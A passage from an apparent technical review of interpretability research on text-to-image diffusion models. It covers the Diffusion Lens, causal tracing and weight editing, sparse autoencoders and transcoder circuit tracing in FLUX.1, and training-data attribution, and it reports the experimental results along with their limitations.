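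picture = Diffusion(normalise(hˡ))

The symbol hˡ stands for the vectors of all tokens after layer l. The method needs no extra training. Toker and colleagues applied it to every fourth layer of the encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, with four seeds per prompt.

In DeepFloyd, pictures for single-object prompts first became correct somewhere between layers 4 and 16. Prompts that added a colour needed layers 16–20, and prompts for two objects with different colours needed layers 20–24. Earlier layers often produced the right objects in the wrong relation. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud.

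Uncommon animals also took more layers to appear. The researchers used Wikipedia page views to roughly measure how common an animal was in the training data, and checked this measure against the captions in LAION. Common animals such as the kangaroo could appear by layer 8, while accurate pictures of uncommon ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, came mostly from the top layers. DeepFloyd's T5 encoder tended to move from a generic animal to a mammal to the right species, whereas in Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder the first meaningful picture usually already resembled the final animal.

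The lens also helps diagnose errors. When DeepFloyd failed on a simple prompt with a colour or a spatial relation, an earlier layer had produced a correct picture in about 80% of cases. The encoder had apparently represented the scene correctly, then lost that representation in later layers. When the model failed on unfamiliar animals or famous people, earlier layers rarely produced a correct picture, so it probably lacked the knowledge.

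These results required a lot of labelling, because someone had to judge what each picture showed. Toker and colleagues collected answers to about 66,560 questions, 37% from the vision-language model GPT-4V and the rest from ten human annotators. They based their main results on the human answers and found that GPT-4V's answers largely matched them.

An early layer may contain information even if the lens produces a bad picture from it. The denoising network learned to use vectors from the last layer, so it may not be able to use the same information in the form it takes in an earlier layer. The lens therefore shows when information becomes usable for drawing, which may be later than when the encoder first represents it.

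*Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) extends the idea to FLUX.2, where text tokens keep changing inside the denoising network. Its method takes the text tokens after a chosen block and substitutes them for the text vectors in a new run with an empty prompt. The resulting picture shows what information the tokens contained after that block, including information from a reference image.

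### Does restoring a layer show where the knowledge is?

Causal tracing shows that with a clean output from the text encoder's first self-attention layer, the rest of the model can produce Van Gogh's style. This does not prove that the layer stores the style, because it may only pass on a clean version of the artist's name, from which later layers retrieve the style.

The Diffusion Lens results support this second reading. If the first layer stored everything about a dik-dik, accurate pictures should not come mostly from the top layers. Toker and colleagues present their findings as an alternative to the view that facts are stored in specific layers. The evidence is weaker for CLIP, where the pictures changed less from layer to layer, and the lens may miss information in the early layers. But both findings can be true if the first layer identifies the subject and later ones add the details.

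Another experiment by Basu and colleagues shows a similar problem in the U-Net. They restored one layer's activations and replaced the whole text embedding with noise in every cross-attention layer after it. Restoring a convolutional layer in the first half of the U-Net could still bring back the object from the caption, so the restored activations must have contained a good deal of information about the object. Earlier layers or the text encoder could have supplied that information, so finding information about an apple in a layer's activations does not mean that the layer's weights contain the knowledge of apples.

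A negative result is also hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that transformers can represent the same information in many components. If three layers each supply part of a style, restoring any one of them may have little effect, and tracing one layer at a time would then miss all three.

### Closed-form editing as a test

If a layer controls a concept, changing the layer's weights should change the concept, and the same change in another layer should affect it less. Basu and colleagues tested this with Diff-QuickFix, which edits one matrix in a self-attention layer of the text encoder. The edit is closed-form, meaning a formula gives the new weights directly, without training.

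To replace the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, for example, let k be the vector that enters the matrix for "Eiffel Tower" and v the output that the original matrix W′ produces for "Taj Mahal". The new matrix W should turn k into v but otherwise stay close to W′:

minimise Σᵢ ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²

The sum covers all the pairs of captions in the edit, and λ sets the penalty for changing the matrix. The solution is:

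W = (λW′ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

Suppose the matrices are single numbers, with an old weight of 2, an input of 1 and a desired output of 5. If λ = 1, the new weight is (2 + 5) / (1 + 1) = 3.5, halfway between the old weight and the weight of 5 that would give the desired output. If λ = 0.1, the new weight is about 4.7, which nearly gives the desired output but changes the weight more.

The edit takes less than a second, about a thousandth of the time fine-tuning takes. After an edit to update the US president, the pictures' CLIP score for Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for Joe Biden, president at the time, rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The researchers also edited the other 11 self-attention layers in the same way, and none of those edits had the intended effect. This control makes the result much stronger than one successful edit would be alone.

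Another possible explanation is that the first self-attention layer is the best place to intercept the concept of the Eiffel Tower but not the place that stores it. Tokens first exchange information in this layer. Once it has passed information about the tower to the tokens that follow, a later edit to the tower's own token may come too late. The edited model could still put an Eiffel Tower in pictures of Parisian scenery, and Basu and colleagues accept that their edit does not remove the concept from the U-Net.

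### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

Experiments on language models give a strong reason for caution. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and then edited each fact at several layers. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest.

Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between the tracing results and the edits' success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible change at every tested layer except the last. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing may still show correctly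 which activations contain a fact, but a successful edit does not confirm that result.

Image models have not been studied in the same detail, but they seem to have a similar gap. Basu and colleagues could remove an attribute from DeepFloyd's pictures by changing the prompt in a few layers, yet closed-form edits to the same layers worked poorly. They attribute this to the editing method, which changes the response to the last token of the subject. With CLIP, this token contains most of the relevant information, but with T5, some of it is also in later tokens. So a failed edit does not prove that the location was wrong, either.

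In a useful comparison, Zaleska and colleagues took 100 pictures that SDXL had generated from "a photo of the USA president" and tried to turn the president into Barack Obama. The less an intervention changes, the more similar the result is to the original picture.

| Self-attention layers changed | Pictures that became Obama | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the most accurate probes | 83% | 0.893 |
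| 20 chosen at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

The probes clearly helped to choose layers, since edits to the layers they selected succeeded 32 percentage points more often than edits to random layers. But edits to the random layers still worked half the time, so someone who had tried only those might have concluded that they were the layers that determine the president. An edit supports a claim about location only to the extent that it works better there than elsewhere.

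Fine-tuning fewer blocks has practical benefits even if those blocks only approximately match where the knowledge is located. Zarei and colleagues removed artists' styles from PixArt-α by fine-tuning five of its 28 blocks. This worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, did less damage to other styles, and used about 30% less memory. Because they compared this method with full fine-tuning, the benefits could come partly from changing fewer weights, regardless of which blocks they chose.

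A model that no longer depicts a concept may still retain knowledge of it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes methods that destroy this knowledge from those that redirect the model to something else, and notes that concepts reported as erased have sometimes been recovered. It also found that more thorough erasure tends to harm unrelated concepts more.

### A common toolkit

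Each of these experiments came with its own code, so it is laborious to try the same intervention at another layer or on another model. In March, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) released *DreamReader*, an open-source toolkit that can test which components affect a picture, steer activations towards a concept, translate activations between two models or components, and train sparse autoencoders. Users describe an experiment in a configuration file, and the toolkit records the seeds and settings so that others can repeat it.

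DreamReader also brings in methods from language models, including LoReFT, which learns a small change to activations, restricted to a few directions. Prakash and colleagues used it to add spectacles to people and characters in SDXL Turbo images. They trained it on about 1,000 prompts with and without spectacles, separately for the first half, the middle and the second half of the U-Net.

The best location depended on the prompt. Changing the first half worked for Simba, the cartoon lion, while changing the second half worked best for the film pirate Jack Sparrow. It also lowered the Jack Sparrow picture's CLIP score from 0.32 to 0.25, so the picture matched its prompt less well. For some other prompts, the spectacles did not appear reliably. The test was small, but it gives little support to the idea that one part of the U-Net controls spectacles in general.

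In the other case study, the researchers took a steering direction from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used a small network to translate it for the original model. They give two examples, and in one the translated direction makes a child look sad. This suggests that the two models represent some concepts in similar ways, though the models are closely related and two examples are too few to show how often the translation works. DreamReader did not yet support FLUX models at its release, so researchers could not use it to repeat Zarei and colleagues' tests on FLUX.1.

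## Sparse features and circuits

Finding the layers that control Van Gogh's style does not show what the numbers inside them represent. Many of these numbers, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders and transcoders to look for features that combine many neurons. Circuit tracing then links features across layers to explain how some activate others.

### Superposition

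One possible reason for the neurons' mixed responses is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space instead of a single neuron.

Two neurons, for example, can represent three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, with negative results replaced by zero. If only "fur" is active, with a strength of 1, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If "fur" and "red" are both active with a strength of 1, each reads only 0.5, because each lowers the other's reading by 0.5. With three features and only two neurons, at least one neuron has to respond to more than one feature.

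Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. Surkov and colleagues give the example of Michael Jordan, whom a network could represent with a handful of features such as "person" and "played basketball", leaving the others inactive. To show how many features could fit, they cite a mathematical result that a space with d dimensions has room for at least exp(dε²/8) directions whose dot products with one another are no larger than ε. FLUX.1's running state has 3,072 numbers at each position, so if ε is 0.2, it has room for at least 4.7 million such directions.

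### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions from recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths s, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions f, each multiplied by its strength:

h′ = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + b

Here b is a learned constant. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to reduce this loss:

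L = ‖h − h′‖² + λ‖s‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Suppose the SAE can rebuild an activation with 10 features and a squared error of 5, or with 30 features and a squared error of 2. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 6 and 5, so the version with 30 features has the lower loss. If λ is 0.2, the losses are 7 and 8, so the version with 10 does. The researcher's choice of λ therefore affects how finely the SAE divides an activation.

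Gradient training can't directly minimise the number of active features, so researchers usually penalise the sum of their strengths instead, or keep only the k strongest features and set the rest to zero. Another common problem is dead features, which never become active and so never learn. Surkov and colleagues added a second loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct activations too, and had none left at the end of training.

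An SAE learns its features without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature represents, usually from the images where it is most active.

### Features in SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on four of the 11 blocks that bring text into SDXL Turbo, choosing those whose removal changed the images most. They ran the model on 1.5 million captions and recorded what each block added at every position, collecting 384 million activations per block. Each SAE had 5,120 features, four times the number of neurons in each activation. With ten features active at a time, the SAEs captured 59–74% of the variation in the activations, depending on the block.

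To test whether features had consistent meanings, the researchers took ten pictures from the top 5% for each feature and used CLIP to measure how similar they were. The average similarity was 0.70–0.76 for SAE features, compared with 0.65–0.67 for neurons and 0.57 for random pictures. Pictures from the same prompt scored 0.89.

GPT-4o wrote a caption for each feature in one block, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". When the researchers generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest to a feature's caption, the feature was active in 60% of them on average, compared with 6% for random prompts. Either the captions were imprecise or SDXL Turbo sometimes ignored part of the prompt. GPT-4o's captions for the other blocks were too poor to use.

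The strongest evidence comes from moving features between pictures. The researchers ran two similar prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny, from the same starting noise. They then added the pig's most distinctive features to the bunny's run and removed some of the bunny's own features. A good edit makes the picture match the pig prompt better while changing little else.

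Surkov and colleagues tested nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 examples each. SAE features beat neurons in every category except deleting objects, where the object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. With the same exception, SAE features also beat copying the block's whole output from one run to the other, though the researchers call this simpler method "highly effective". The features allow finer control, but the simpler method can also move the pig.

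When a model uses guidance, the effect of the same intervention depends on how it is applied to the passes with and without the prompt. Adding a tiger-stripe feature to both passes in SDXL produced no visible stripes, even at twice the usual strength, because guidance amplifies the difference between the passes, and a feature added to both largely cancels out. The intervention worked best when the researchers added the feature to the pass with the prompt and subtracted it from the other.

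### Features in FLUX.1

FLUX.1 was harder to decompose. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1 [schnell], a version distilled to generate images in only a few steps. At first, more than 99% of the features were dead. A few dozen directions contained most of the variation in the activations, so learning other directions barely reduced the SAEs' reconstruction error. Rescaling the activations so that all directions varied by similar amounts reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

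Shabalin and colleagues used the vision-language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the features. The model first described what the highlighted areas of several pictures had in common, then scored whether this description fitted the highlighted area of another picture. SAE features generally scored higher than neurons, although a few neurons scored exceptionally high.

They also tried ITDA, a faster method that builds its dictionary from recorded activations instead of learning new directions. Its features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's represented more concrete things, such as hats and faces. The automatic scores didn't reflect this difference and were similar for both methods.

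Adding a feature often had the expected effect, but only if the prompt was already related to it. A feature for anime style changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". The researchers added features during the first five of seven steps, because doing so at every step caused visible flaws. Subtracting a feature removed only small details, and only in some cases.

These SAEs were trained only on the first denoising step, when the latent is pure noise. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) introduces diffusion-transformer SAEs that take the denoising step into account. It reports features at several levels, including 3D structure and object class, and uses them for image editing and style transfer.

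### Why circuit tracing uses transcoders

An SAE can show that "stop sign" features are active in one layer and "red" features in a later one, but not how the "stop sign" features affect the "red" ones. The layers are separated by multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that process each position separately. Inside an MLP, the effect of one feature depends on which others are active, so researchers have to re-estimate the link between two SAE features for every input.

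Mazur and colleagues therefore used transcoders, which earlier researchers had developed for language models. An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

MLP(x) ≈ W₂z + b₂

The matrix W₁ detects features in the input, z gives their strengths, and each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the output. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. As in an SAE, a penalty keeps most strengths at zero.

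Mazur and colleagues also adjust the input x for the denoising step, as TIDE does for SAEs. When they removed this adjustment in two layers, the transcoders for image tokens did about as well as before. For text tokens, the error roughly doubled in one layer, and in the other the transcoder needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features.

They trained 32 transcoders, one for text tokens and one for image tokens in each of the first 16 of FLUX.1 [schnell]'s 19 double-stream blocks. Each has 49,152 features and about 304 million parameters. Together, the transcoders have 9.7 billion parameters, close to the 12 billion in the transformer they help explain. Training six transcoders took about ten hours on one H100 processor. In a separate comparison in three blocks, transcoders matched or slightly outperformed SAEs at balancing accuracy and sparsity.

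When the transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs at once, the pictures kept their overall composition but differed in textures and small objects. The similarity between the new and original latents averaged 0.78, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

### Making the model locally linear

To trace a circuit, Mazur and colleagues choose one prompt, one denoising step and one target feature at one position. They run FLUX.1 once, record its internal values and freeze everything that would make the contributions of earlier features impossible to add up:

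- Attention keeps the weights it had in this run, so it becomes a fixed mixture of the tokens' values.
- Each normalisation layer, which rescales activations, keeps dividing by the same number.
- Each transcoder keeps the same set of active features.
- The difference between each transcoder's prediction and the true MLP output becomes a constant, which the method adds back.

With these parts frozen, the modified model still gives almost exactly the original output for this prompt and step. The target's value before ReLU, h*, is then a constant b* plus a sum of contributions:

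h* − b* = Σ A

For an earlier feature with strength z and output direction f, the contribution is:

A = z · (g ⊙ m)ᵀf

Here g is the gradient, which measures how much the target would change if the running state changed at that point. The vector m contains the fixed multipliers that FLUX.1 applies to the MLP's output, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The sum also includes the original text and image inputs and the transcoders' errors.

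Suppose the target is a feature for red areas and h* − b* is 10. Features associated with stop signs might contribute 12, features for "white" −5, and all other sources 3. The graph would then show that the stop sign pushed the picture towards red more strongly than the word "white" pushed it away.

### Building and pruning the graph

The sum above gives only the direct sources of one target. To find out what activated those sources, Mazur and colleagues repeat the calculation further back:

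1. Run one backward pass from the target to find the contributions of all earlier sources.
2. Score each feature found by its influence on the target through the part of the graph built so far.
3. Trace the sources of the 50 features with the highest scores, update the scores and continue, up to 1,000 backward passes in total.
4. Combine the contributions of features not yet traced into error terms.
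5. Merge copies of the same feature at different positions by adding their contributions.
6. Keep the most influential features that together account for 80% of the influence in each stream, then the links that account for 98% of what remains.

Circuit tracing takes about 40 minutes per graph on one H100 GPU. It explains one feature at a time, which makes it practical, unlike the pixel-by-pixel gradient method that Tang and colleagues rejected.

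The table shows the median size of a graph for an image feature.

| Stage | Features and other sources | Links |
|---|---|---|
| After tracing | 10,356 | 1,442,714 |
| After merging positions | 900 | 272,805 |
| After pruning | 310 | 16,297 |

Even the pruned graphs are too large to read in full, so Mazur and colleagues inspected 50 to 100 sources in each and grouped features that were active on the same words. Merging positions can also hide a feature that activates the target in one place and suppresses it in another.

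Because the graph describes a partly frozen model, its predictions need testing in the original model. For 86 graphs, the researchers removed influential features one at a time from the unmodified FLUX.1 and measured the effect on other features. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, where 1 means a perfect ordering, averaged 0.68 for image-feature graphs and 0.55 for text-feature graphs. The graphs are a reasonable guide to which links matter most, but they often get the order of weaker links wrong.

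### Text matters most at the start

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at each of FLUX.1 [schnell]'s four steps and measured how much of the attribution came from text. They repeated this at matching noise levels in FLUX.1 [dev], which uses 50 steps, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which uses 40.

| Share of noise in the latent | Text share, FLUX.1 [schnell] | Text share, FLUX.1 [dev] | Text share, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
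|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 75% | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 50% | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 25% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

The two FLUX.1 models behaved very similarly after the first step, while text kept much more influence in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Some decline in text's influence is unsurprising, since the latent contains no picture at the start. In each graph, the incoming latent also counts as an image source, even if earlier steps put a cat there because of the prompt. The table therefore shows when the text acts directly but doesn't measure how much of the finished picture depends on it.

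An intervention in FLUX.1 [schnell] supports the result. The researchers multiplied text features for "cat" by −30, using 12 prompts with three seeds each. The cat disappeared from 72.2% of the pictures when they did this during the first two steps, but from none when they did it during the last two.

### Features that affect an object indirectly

A graph can include features that an ordinary search would miss because they aren't active on the object's name. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", Mazur and colleagues found text features that respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing these context features often turned the bat into a plain wooden stick, whereas suppressing the features for "baseball bat" more often replaced or removed the object.

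Annotators measured such effects by comparing pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them. They judged that the object had kept its shape but was no longer recognisable as a bat in 87.5% of cases for the context features and 27.1% for the bat features. A vision-language model put the figure for the context features at only 37.5%, because it still labelled many of the sticks as bats. The context features had the larger effect in both evaluations, but the size of that effect depended heavily on whether the annotators or the model judged the pictures.

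Another graph contained a text feature that was active on "dog" and suppressed features for cats. Reversing this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone did so in 2.8% of pictures. Doing both at lower strengths worked in 36.1%. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reversing the text feature, because the strength applied to the dog features also changed.

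In another experiment, the graph helped to find a better place to intervene. A feature in layer 12 was active on reflections, and by far the largest source in its graph was a similar feature in layer 11. Among cases where suppression weakened or removed a reflection, the water or mirror stayed intact 37.5% of the time for the layer 12 feature and 86.4% of the time for the layer 11 feature. Suppressing two other layer 11 features that ranked low in the graph left all 85 test pictures unchanged, so a large intervention in this layer does not automatically alter the picture.

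### The white stop sign

Given the prompt "a white stop sign on the road", FLUX.1 [schnell] usually generates a red one. Mazur and colleagues traced an image feature in layer 10 that is active on red areas of any object. In its graph, text features on the words "stop sign" raised the feature's activation more than features for "white" lowered it.

This suggests suppressing both the red feature and the text features that activate it. The researchers multiplied the red feature by −80, alone or together with three of these text features. They tested 30 seeds each for the stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate. Suppressing the red feature alone gave the requested colour in a minority of pictures. Suppressing all four features gave it in 26 to 30 of the 30 pictures for each prompt.

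Changing four features might work better than changing one, regardless of which features they are. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which every method changed the red feature and three others, which each method chose differently. They added five more prompts, for a total of 240 pictures per method, and one annotator labelled the pictures without knowing which method had produced each one.

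| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| With the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| With the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| With the three most often active alongside it (co-activation) | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
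| With three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph produced the requested colour 82.1% of the time and co-activation 76.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The graph's clearer advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects, 13.8% compared with 21.7%. But when the vision-language model labelled the same pictures, this gap shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points and was not significant either.

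The average also hides a large difference between prompts. The graph's features destroyed the object in about 33 of the 240 pictures, and 30 of those came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate". Mazur and colleagues suggest that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so suppressing everything associated with red removes the strawberry too. Because there were only eight prompts, replacing one or two could change the comparison considerably.

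The graph's advantage is clearer in the comparison on other models. Here the vision-language model did all the labelling, and the percentages cover only pictures whose original version it labelled red.

| Model | Requested colour, graph | Requested colour, co-activation | Destroyed, graph | Destroyed, co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 79.3% | 72.1% | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 81.9% | 62.7% | 7.2% | 31.3% |
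| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 65.7% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 57.6% |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph's features still destroyed a third of the objects. The researchers repeated only two experiments on other models, this one and the one on the text's changing influence, so the results for bats, dogs and reflections apply only to FLUX.1 [schnell].

### Faults that tracing did not fix

Some errors persisted even when the relevant text features were present. For prompts like "a room without a cat", FLUX.1 [schnell] had text features for emptiness but usually drew the cat anyway. Strengthening these features raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%, while suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat every time. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the information about emptiness forms correctly in the text tokens but does not reach the image.

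Counting was only partly controllable. With prompts that asked for five objects, the unmodified model drew 5.31 on average. Strengthening the features for "three" lowered the average to 4.33, and strengthening those for "seven" raised it to 8.05, so the features changed the number in the right direction. But strengthening the features for "five" raised the average to 6.44, further from five than the unmodified model's. The model seems to represent relative quantity better than exact numbers.

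### How much of the model a graph explains

A graph explains why one feature had its value at one position and one denoising step. On average, earlier features account for 46% of an image feature's value, excluding the constant, while errors account for 30% and the original inputs for 12%. The rest is lost to cutoffs and pruning. Graphs for text features are much more complete, with earlier features accounting for 84% of the value.

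Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph can show that information passed from "stop sign" to an image position but not why that position attended to those words. The graphs also omit the last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks. The effects of an intervention pass through these blocks before reaching the picture, so part of the route from the red feature to a red sign remains unexplained.

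Mazur and colleagues found the case studies through an exploratory search, inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention worked. This reduces the risk that they reported only successes, but the examples don't show how often a graph of a randomly chosen feature would be useful.

### Are sparse features the model's own units?

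Researchers disagree about whether sparse features are the units that a model uses or just a convenient way for people to describe its activations. Interpretable examples are weak evidence for the first view. Shabalin and colleagues cite research in which SAEs produced interpretable features even from untrained transformers with random weights. They warn that their own scoring may similarly reward simple properties of the pictures, such as colour. They did not run the same test on FLUX.1 with random weights.

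In their comparison with ITDA, two dictionaries for the same layer had similar scores, but one contained mostly colours and textures and the other more hats and faces. If both describe the activations about equally well, the score is no reason to think that either contains the features the model itself uses. The researcher also chooses the dictionary size and the penalty on active features, and these choices affect how many features there are and how they divide up the activations.

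*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists further problems with SAEs. A dictionary can contain duplicate features or split one concept into several narrower ones. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one, so that a "dog" feature, for example, stays inactive on poodles. Retraining the same SAE from a different random start can also change its features.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. Surkov and colleagues' features changed pictures in SDXL as well as SDXL Turbo, and Mazur and colleagues' graphs predicted effects in the unmodified FLUX.1 reasonably well. These features must therefore correspond to directions that affect the model's calculations. They may not be the only or most basic units, because many other directions could also affect the picture. Multiplying a feature by −80 also takes the model far outside its normal range, so the result may be weak evidence of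 what the feature does at its usual strength.

Any set of features that works reliably is enough to fix the stop sign, but claims that a graph shows the model's actual mechanism need stronger evidence. One useful test would be to train several sets of transcoders on FLUX.1 from different random starts and check whether the graphs trace the red sign to the same kinds of features. The experiments on FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are the closest to this test, since each used newly trained transcoders and the features from the graph again worked best. But the models also differed, so the results support the tracing method more than any particular set of features.

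## Tracing an image to its training data

Circuit tracing can follow the red of a stop sign back to the words "stop sign" in the prompt, but not to the photographs from which FLUX.1 learned that stop signs are red. Training-data attribution is meant to find those photographs.

### The test that nobody can run

*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) defines influence by a counterfactual. A set of training images is influential for a generated picture if a model retrained from scratch without them can no longer produce that picture. For a single training image i, one way to measure this is:

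influenceᵢ = L(x̂; θ₋ᵢ) − L(x̂; θ)

Here x̂ is the generated picture, θ is the original weights, θ₋ᵢ is the weights after retraining without image i, and L is the denoising loss on x̂. If retraining without image i raises the loss from 0.100 to 0.103, the image's influence is 0.003.

Carlini and colleagues, who recovered memorised pictures from Imagen, put Stable Diffusion's training set at 160 million images and the cost of training one large diffusion model in the millions of dollars. At $1 million per run, retraining the model once without each image to measure its influence would cost $160 trillion. Training Stable Diffusion took about a month, so consecutive runs would take about 13 million years. Repeating this for all 5.8 billion entries in LAION-5B would take about 480 million years.

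Testing the effect of removing each image individually could still give misleading results. If the data contain 100 near-identical copies of a photograph, removing one changes almost nothing because 99 remain, so every copy would appear to have almost no influence. Removing images in groups avoids this problem, but each additional image doubles the number of possible groups.

### Estimating influence from gradients

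Gradient-based methods estimate the effect of retraining without doing it. The gradient g of the loss on a picture has one number for each weight in the model, which shows how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The classic estimate, called an influence function, compares two gradients:

influenceᵢ ≈ (1/N) · g(x̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(xᵢ)

N is the number of training images, and H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by the inverse of H gives less importance to changes in directions where that loss curves sharply. Suppose a model has only two weights and multiplying by the inverse of H leaves the gradients unchanged. A generated picture with the gradient (1, 2) and a training picture with the gradient (2, 1) score 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, before dividing by N. A training picture with the gradient (2, −1) scores 0,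 because what the model learned from it did not help with the generated picture.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 890 million parameters. Storing one gradient for each of 160 million images, at two bytes per number, would take about 285 petabytes. Researchers therefore compress the gradients, often by random projection, which makes the estimates less accurate. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) notes that for diffusion models, the result also depends on the denoising step. An image has a different gradient at each noise level, so the methods have to combine several.

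### Working backwards by unlearning

Attribution by Unlearning (AbU), the method that the 2024 paper introduced, reverses the question. It makes the model forget the generated picture and checks which training pictures the model forgets along with it. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, give the two steps as:

θ′ = θ + (α/N) F⁻¹ g(x̂)

scoreᵢ = L(xᵢ; θ′) − L(xᵢ; θ)

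The first step changes the model's weights in the direction that raises the loss on the generated picture. The constant α sets the size of the change. Maximising the loss alone would also make the model forget unrelated things, so F, the Fisher information matrix, protects its other knowledge. The second step measures how much worse the model has become at denoising each training picture.

For a small change in the weights, the score is approximately (α/N) · g(xᵢ)ᵀ F⁻¹ g(x̂), which has the same form as the influence function. Unlike influence-function methods, AbU measures the loss on each training picture directly, so it doesn't need to store or compress per-picture gradients. But each query requires running the altered model on every training picture. With about 100,000 training pictures, one query takes more than two hours.

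Wang and colleagues improved the approximation of F, called the new version AbU+, and then trained a much faster substitute for it. They generated 5,000 pictures, used AbU+ to rank 10,000 similar training pictures by influence for each one, and trained a small network to reproduce the rankings. The network turns each picture and its caption into a vector, so they can find influential pictures by searching for similar vectors.

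### How well the estimates predict retraining

With a small enough model, researchers can run the counterfactual test itself. Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on about 100,000 COCO images and examined 110 pictures it generated. For each picture, they removed the training images that an attribution method ranked highest, retrained the model from scratch, and generated the picture again from the same noise. They did this with 500, 1,000 and 4,000 images removed, which required 330 new models for each method.

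The table shows how much the loss on the generated picture rose, in thousandths, and the CLIP similarity between the old and new pictures. A good method raises the loss and lowers the similarity.

| Method | Time per query | Loss, 500 removed | Loss, 4,000 removed | Similarity, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.79 |
| Visual similarity (DINO) | 0.012 seconds | 4.8 | 8.1 | 0.63 |
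| D-TRAK, gradient-based | 47 seconds | 5.4 | 9.6 | 0.64 |
| AbU+, unlearning-based | 2.3 hours | 5.8 | 10.7 | 0.58 |
| Fast substitute for AbU+ | 0.019 seconds | 5.3 | 9.4 | 0.61 |

Removing 500 or 4,000 random images raised the loss by the same amount, so retraining alone must account for most of that rise. Removing the 4,000 images chosen by AbU+ raised the loss by 7.2 more than removing 4,000 random ones, and choosing images by visual similarity alone produced almost two-thirds of that extra rise. Visual similarity is therefore a reasonable first way to look for influential images, though it misses some. D-TRAK did slightly better than AbU+ when Wang and colleagues compared the pictures pixel by pixel, so the best method depends on the measure.

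Attribution must be fast if it is to support payments to artists. Image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, and more than two hours of computing would cost far more than that. The fast substitute would add little to the price, but it learns only how the training images rank by influence. It can't show whether ten images account for most of a picture or ten thousand contributed a little each, which a payment scheme would need to establish.

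Nobody has run this test on Stable Diffusion, because retraining it even a few hundred times would cost too much. Wang and colleagues could only check whether their fast method agreed with AbU+ on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 100,000 candidate images from LAION-400M per picture. Such agreement does not show that AbU+ is right at this scale, and AbU+ seems to behave differently there. On the COCO model, combined image and text features predicted AbU+'s rankings best after training, and image features alone did better than text features alone. On Stable Diffusion, the predictions were poor without text features.

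### Measuring changes in the output

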